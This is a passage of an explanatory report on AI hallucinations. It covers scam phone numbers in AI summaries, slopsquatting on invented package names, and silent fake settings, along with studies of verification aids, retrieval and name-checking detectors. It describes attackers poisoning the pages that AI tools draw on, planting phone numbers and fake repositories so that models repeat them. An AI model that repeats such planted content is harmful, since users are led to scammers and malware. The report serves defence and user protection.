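In other cases, someone has written the falsehood on purpose and the model repeats it. Android Authority reported that Google's AI summary gave Alex Rivlin, a business owner, a scammer's number when he was trying to call the cruise line Royal Caribbean. Morris's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers* cites a WIRED report that scammers put such numbers on web pages that the summaries draw on. People have lost money this way, according to OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025). Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes fake airline, travel-site and bank call centres that reach victims through chatbots as well as search engines.

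Scams that plant harmful commands in AI chats also belong in this category. The command is real and does what the scammer wants. Attackers can also support a planted detail with false evidence. Netcraft uncovered a campaign in which an attacker offered programmers a fake service for the cryptocurrency network Solana. The service sent their payments to the attacker, who published tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories to make it look genuine. A search for this service would have found many pages recommending it, unlike a search for a purely invented name.

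Surveys tend to mix these problems together. Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, reported in 2026 that about one in ten people always trust a phone number from AI, and that 15% never check whether a number is genuine. In the same survey, 13% said they had seen a fake customer service number, according to IET, a British engineering institution. That figure covers search engines as well as AI tools, and it excludes people who never realised a number was fake.

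### Protective settings that do nothing

An invented setting that fails silently, like "check_userpass", can be a security risk even if nobody exploits the name. The danger comes partly from what the user does next. For example, a small business owner might ask a chatbot how to lock an account after five wrong passwords and get a setting that the system ignores. Believing the lock works, the owner lets staff log in from home. An attacker could then try thousands of passwords without knowing about the invented setting.

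A useless line in a private file differs from slopsquatting because it gives an attacker no false name to find or register. It also lasts longer, because a registry can remove a harmful package for everyone but can't edit thousands of private files.

### How much harm has occurred?

Churilov's figures allow a rough estimate of how often models recommend harmful packages. Suppose models give a million answers to programming questions, and 2.5% of them contain a false package name. If people have registered 1% of those names, and registered names appear as often as the others, 250 answers would contain a name that now installs something. Between 1 and 23 of the 25 registrations in his data were harmful, so at the same rate, between 10 and 230 of the million answers would recommend a harmful package.

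The true number could be lower, because many people never run the command and registries remove malware. The shared names also account for a large part of the false mentions, and the only one anyone registered was empty. An attacker who registered the most common names still available could make the number much higher. Even a few cases could be serious if one of the infected computers held a company's passwords.

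Actual attacks are harder to count. Root.cz describes PhantomRaven, from October 2025, as one of the first large malware campaigns in which researchers recognised slopsquatting. They linked its package names to the practice, but nobody can tell from a name alone where the attacker or the victims found it. The two fake spellcheckers, which nobody linked to a model's inventions, had a little over 1,000 downloads between them. Anyone who later found one on a computer would struggle to tell whether the computer's owner had followed a chatbot, copied a tutorial or made a typing mistake.

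The best-documented harm to ordinary users comes from telephone numbers, but the reported financial losses involve numbers that scammers planted. When a chatbot gave a stranger's number as a company's, the result was mostly nuisance and loss of privacy. Invented web addresses have been linked to real phishing sites, but no victims have been traced. Harm from useless protective settings is the hardest to count, because the settings fail without any visible sign.

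## What helps people catch the error?

A false technical detail is usually easy to expose by comparing it with the real software, its manual or a list of existing names. The chatbot's developers can make that comparison before the answer appears, and a support desk or forum can make it before passing the answer on. If nobody does, the job falls to the user, who often knows the least about the subject.

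### Searching the web

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether search results help people spot wrong answers. They asked 560 people in the United States to rate nine answers to general-knowledge questions. Three were correct, three slightly wrong and three very wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw Google's top three results for each question. A third group had to search for themselves, starting from a ready-made query they could change.

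Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, then their confidence in that rating on a similar scale.

| | Correct answers | Slightly wrong | Very wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy rating, no search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Accuracy rating, fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Accuracy rating, own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| Confidence, no search results | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.74 |
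| Confidence, fixed results | 4.09 | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Confidence, own search | 4.32 | 3.73 | 3.90 |

People rated wrong answers lower when they had search results, by about the same amount whether the results were fixed or came from their own searches. Only people who searched for themselves also rated correct answers higher. The gap between ratings of correct and slightly wrong answers grew from 0.32 points without search results to 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with people's own searches, so the results helped people tell answers apart and did not just make them suspicious. Even so, people still rated slightly wrong answers above the midpoint of 3 on average.

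Searching also made people more confident in their ratings of correct answers. For slightly wrong answers, the differences in confidence between groups could be due to chance. People who said they enjoy hard thinking were more confident throughout, but no better at recognising the slightly wrong answers.

Search will probably help less with an obscure setting than it did in this experiment, where about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. A search for an invented setting may find nothing, and a novice may conclude that the query was wrong. The third group also had to upload a screenshot of each search, which people at home don't have to do.

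### A cheap check of a command, a setting and a package

A user can check many details without understanding the whole answer. Suppose a chatbot recommends "git push --amend". The user can type "git push -h", which lists the command's options without sending any files, and see that "--amend" is not among them.

Looking up an option in a program's help takes less than a minute, but it shows only whether the option exists. A user can confirm from the help for "rm" that "-r" and "-f" are real, but still has to understand what they delete. The check also runs the program, so it is unsafe for a package the user has just installed on a chatbot's advice.

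To verify the option "check_userpass", the user can open the manual with "man pwquality.conf" or find it on the web, then search for the name. The user will find no match, but can find "usercheck" by reading the list of options. The hard part for a non-expert is finding the right manual for their version of the software.

A more demanding test is to see whether the line changes anything. On a spare account, an administrator could try to set a password containing the username, first with the line in the file and then without it. The system would reject the password both times, because the real username check is on by default. Testing only with the line in place would make the invented setting look effective.

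A package needs a different check, because a package with the recommended name may exist and still be the wrong one. A model may recommend "tabula" for PDF files, and PyPI has a package with that name, but its page describes a tool for plain-text tables and shows no update since 2012. Both details are signs that it is the wrong package. It is safer to follow the installation instructions on the website of the PDF tool's maker, which lead to "tabula-py".

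| Check | Can a non-expert do it? | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look for the option in the built-in help | Yes, if the program is already installed | A real option that does the wrong thing |
| Look for the setting in the maker's manual | Usually, after finding the right manual | A real setting with a wrong value |
| Compare results with and without the line | Sometimes, with a spare account or device | Effects that appear later |
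| Read the package's description, age and owner | Yes, but judging the owner takes experience | A harmful package with a convincing page |
| Follow the link from the maker's website | Yes | A fake website |

None of these checks reveals a wrong diagnosis, and a missing name is not proof of an invention.

### Explanations, sources and highlighted words

Designers can change what people see beside an answer. A useful change makes people accept fewer wrong answers without also rejecting more correct ones.

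Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations and sources with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Most people in a pilot study had got the questions wrong. Without explanations or sources, participants accepted 67.2% of the correct answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones.

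*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested ways of showing a model's uncertainty. The study gave hard medical questions to 192 people with degrees but no medical jobs. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. Others saw a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on the most uncertain words. When shown none of these, participants accepted 82.7% of the model's correct answers and 51.7% of its wrong ones.

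The table shows how much each addition changed acceptance, in percentage points.

| Added to the answer | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | +11.0 | +4.6 | Kim and colleagues |
| Sources | +6.2 | −10.0 | Kim and colleagues |
| Explanation and sources | +12.7 | −1.3 | Kim and colleagues |
| Highlighted words | +5.9 | +5.6 | Villavicencio and colleagues |
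| Scores for each step | −0.7 | +0.2 | Villavicencio and colleagues |
| One score for the answer | −6.1 | +3.4 | Villavicencio and colleagues |

Sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, and they also raised acceptance of correct ones. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers. Of the three uncertainty displays, only highlighting changed overall acceptance significantly, raising it about equally for right and wrong answers. No display made participants' final answers more accurate.

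A general warning worked somewhat better in the earlier experiment on warnings. With it, people caught slightly more fabrications and rated correct answers about the same.

People still accepted 68.2% of the wrong answers that came with sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening sources may not explain the whole difference. The study's sources were also real and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's links often are not.

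People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Three questions are too few to be sure that the contradictions caused the difference. Readers don't need expertise to notice a contradiction, but when an AI invents a setting, the explanation it invents usually agrees with it, so there is often no contradiction to notice.

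Step-by-step scores also led people to check less. People who saw the scores opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores, and they searched the web less often. Other link figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with these, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. One participant did not check because the AI tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

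Highlighting uncertain passages may mislead people about the rest of the text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a tool for this kind of highlighting, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked passages. The danger is greatest when a model repeats a false claim every time, because a method that looks for disagreement between answers will rate that claim as certain. Many invented package names reappear in every repeated run, so a tool that uses this method could leave them unmarked.

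The evidence on highlighting is also mixed. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. The highlighting seems to have made people more suspicious in general rather than better at judging which answers were correct.

In their own experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues compared several ways of showing confidence or sources. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. When an AI's instructions fail without any visible sign, users never learn that the answer was wrong, so their first impression may last.

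The same researchers interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A score meant to prompt users to check an answer can therefore discourage them from checking it.

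People rarely use links in ordinary chat windows either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine AI systems. Even with ChatGPT, where the students used references most, they pointed at only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. The study is very small, but its results are consistent with those of the larger experiment.

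The number of links is also a poor guide to quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often chatbots cited sources did not correspond to how accurately they answered questions about the news.

Evidence may work better when people can read it without leaving the answer. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window with the steps and results behind a claim about data. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and wrong claims less so. For wrong claims, they also worked better than showing the computer code. A chatbot giving technical instructions could similarly show the relevant lines of the manual beside each setting, though the experiments did not test such instructions.

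### Looking things up before answering

Developers can also stop some fabrications before anyone sees them. With retrieval, the system finds relevant text, such as the current manual, and adds it to the prompt, so the model can copy the name of a setting instead of producing it from memory. This should work better than including only a link, as the password study's prompts did.

In August 2026, Djire and colleagues reported tests of seven defences that work while a model is writing its answer, using eight small open models and four programming languages. Retrieval, which gave each model five entries from the package registry to help with the task, achieved the largest reduction of any method. It lowered the average share of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%.

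On average, retrieval reduced the share of inventions by 10.7 percentage points for Python, 23.4 for Ruby and 24.9 for Rust, but increased it by 12.7 for JavaScript. With the smallest Gemma model, the JavaScript rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the npm index or the way they searched it. A developer who adds retrieval without testing it could make the advice worse.

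Two methods that used no outside information reduced the average to 25.6%: always picking the most likely next piece of text, and having the model criticise and revise its own list up to five times. Some more elaborate methods did worse than no defence. DoLa, which compares the signals in a model's earlier and later layers, raised the rate to 38.0%. It can change which name the model produces but doesn't check whether that name exists.

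When the question contained a false package name, either retrieval or self-revision gave the best result in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language, but the best result was sometimes poor. With the larger Gemma model, retrieval cut the error rate from 77.2% to 11.4% in Python, but only from 90.2% to 82.5% in Ruby.

Retrieval also depends on the pages it finds. An old manual can lead to outdated advice, and a page planted by a scammer can lead to harmful advice.

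### Running the command first

A system can test a command on an isolated machine before recommending it. If the command fails, the model can use the error message to correct its answer before the user runs anything. The chatbot in the network study sent commands to real devices, but its rate of syntax errors does not show how often error messages led it to correct a wrong answer. To measure the benefit of testing commands first, researchers would have to run the same chatbot with and without the tests and count the mistakes that reach users.

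A test run misses silent failures unless the system also checks the result. The file with "check_userpass" would load without an error, so the system would have to compare passwords before and after the change, as the administrator does in the worked check. A test machine may also differ from the user's. If the command installs a harmful package, the test itself will infect the test machine, so the system needs to look up the package before running anything.

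### Checking names against a list

A program can check package names against the registry. *Names Can Hurt*, also from August 2026, describes a two-layer detector that does this for Python. It collects the package names in code written by a model and looks up each one on PyPI. If a name does not exist there, the detector flags it, unless a list of 24 known exceptions matches it to a real package, as it does "cv2" to "opencv-python". If the name exists, the second layer judges it mainly by whether its record lists a maintainer and a link to GitHub.

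When the detector flags a name, the model tries again. If the detector flags the second attempt too, a larger model takes over. The researchers tested the system on 300 requests, about a third of which they had designed to lead the model to invent packages. The first attempt passed the detector for 186 requests, the second for another 28, and the larger model's for 14 more. In total, 228 requests (76%) produced an answer that passed, and the other 72 would have come with a warning not to install the package.

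"Clean" means only that the detector flagged nothing, and the program could still have failed at its task. The smaller model gave up on close to zero percent of requests for some routine work and 73% for the hardest bait. The larger model also failed on 71 of the 85 requests it received, often because it invented the same names. Both models were from Meta's Llama family, so a model from another company might have done better.

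Checking only whether a package name exists on PyPI would have missed about half of the flags (90 of 179), because those names are listed there. The paper describes them as low-quality or lookalike packages, but some may be false alarms, which would make half an overestimate. Six of the names, accounting for 54 of the 90 flags, are ones that correct code uses to import a real package, such as "skimage" for "scikit-image", and the detector checks import lines as well as install commands. Without these six names, the check would have missed 36 of 125 flags (29%), which is still too many to rely on it alone.

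In the second layer, a simple rule based on the maintainer and the GitHub link did as well as the trained classifier. This makes the check easy to run but also easy to fool, because an attacker can add a link to a convincing page. A new, honest package may also have few details in its record and look suspicious for months.

The workplace messaging service Slack checks whether the items its assistant, Slackbot, refers to exist. It replaces references to nonexistent files, messages, people or channels with labels such as "Link not found" or "User not found". Slack can do this because it has its own records of a workplace's files and people, whereas a general chatbot has no such record of, for example, the menus on every router.

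Slack advises people to review the whole answer when they see one of these labels. This is sensible because an answer with one invented item may contain other mistakes. An answer without labels can also be wrong, since a real message may not support the claim beside it. Slack's help page gives no figures on how many errors the labels catch or how people respond to them.

### Rules for support desks and forums

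People who run a support desk or forum can label AI answers, review them before posting, offer a human contact and publish corrections. The experiments above tested none of these measures, so support for them comes mostly from reasoning and individual incidents.

A label could have warned Cursor's customers that "Sam" was a bot, but someone at Meta followed advice that was labelled as AI-generated. A more useful label would show whether and how someone had checked the advice, such as "tested on version 3" or "nobody has tried this command". Researchers could easily test this by showing people the same wrong answer with different labels.

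Human reviewers can stop a wrong answer before it spreads if they know the subject and have time to check. If 5 of every 100 drafts are wrong and reviewers miss 39% of the errors, as participants did in the early Stack Overflow test, about two wrong answers in every 100 will still go out. Reviewers who see mostly good drafts may become less careful and miss more. Review should therefore focus on answers that state a policy or involve changing a security setting or deleting something.

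Letting users contact a person helps those who suspect a problem, but not those who see no reason to ask. It also works only if that person can look up the answer somewhere other than the chatbot. Companies could measure the effect by offering this option to some customers and not others, then comparing how many in each group act on wrong advice.

A correction works best when it reaches the people who received the error. A company that keeps its support emails can search them for a false policy and write to every customer who got it. Forum moderators can correct the original post, but they can't find readers who copied a command and left.

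### Fewer inventions or more answers?

A chatbot that never names a package will never invent one, but it will also be useless to someone who needs a package. Djire and colleagues therefore also scored how useful the recommendations were. They combined precision (P), the share of recommended packages that suit the task, with recall (R), the share of suitable packages that the model recommends:

usefulness = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

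If a model recommends four packages and two of them are among the five suitable ones, P is 0.5 (two of four), R is 0.4 (two of five) and the score is 0.44. An empty answer scores zero. Among the methods the researchers ranked, always picking the most likely next piece of text gave the best balance between avoiding invented packages and recommending useful ones. The ranking leaves out retrieval. The scores are approximate because the researchers judged suitability partly by how similar the packages' descriptions were.

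A model that refuses more questions does not necessarily give safer answers to the others. In Churilov's tests, GPT-5.4-mini refused the most questions but did no better than average on the ones it answered.

Caution is more worthwhile when a mistake would do more harm. In an invented example, a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a more cautious version withholds 5 of the 10 wrong answers along with 15 of the right ones. The cautious version is better only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is likely for a command that could erase a backup, but less likely for a printer setting that is easy to undo. The same reasoning underlies the scoring methods that reward a model for saying "I don't know" during training.

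Whether to show an explanation alongside sources is a similar choice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answered most accurately with sources alone when the chatbot was wrong, but with both sources and an explanation when it was right. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would answer about 69% of questions correctly with sources alone and 74% with both. Sources alone would lead to more correct answers overall only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time. But people shown both would accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers, which matters if those answers are dangerous.

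Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer confident answers. In the search experiment, people who saw search results judged wrong answers more accurately but rated the model lower, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that human raters often prefer confident answers, whether or not they are correct, and that the automatic scoring used in training also tends to favour certainty.

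Pressing a chatbot for an answer can lead it to fabricate one. Slack warns that when Slackbot replies "I don't know," telling it to try again without new instructions is likely to make it invent an answer. It is better to name a channel or document where the answer might be.

If there is a list of real names, a system can avoid part of this trade-off by marking any name that isn't on it instead of refusing the whole answer. In a password file with six real settings and one invented one, it could keep the six and label the seventh "not in the manual". The user would lose nothing useful and would know which name to look up. The label should also make clear that the system checked only the names, because a real setting can still have the wrong value.
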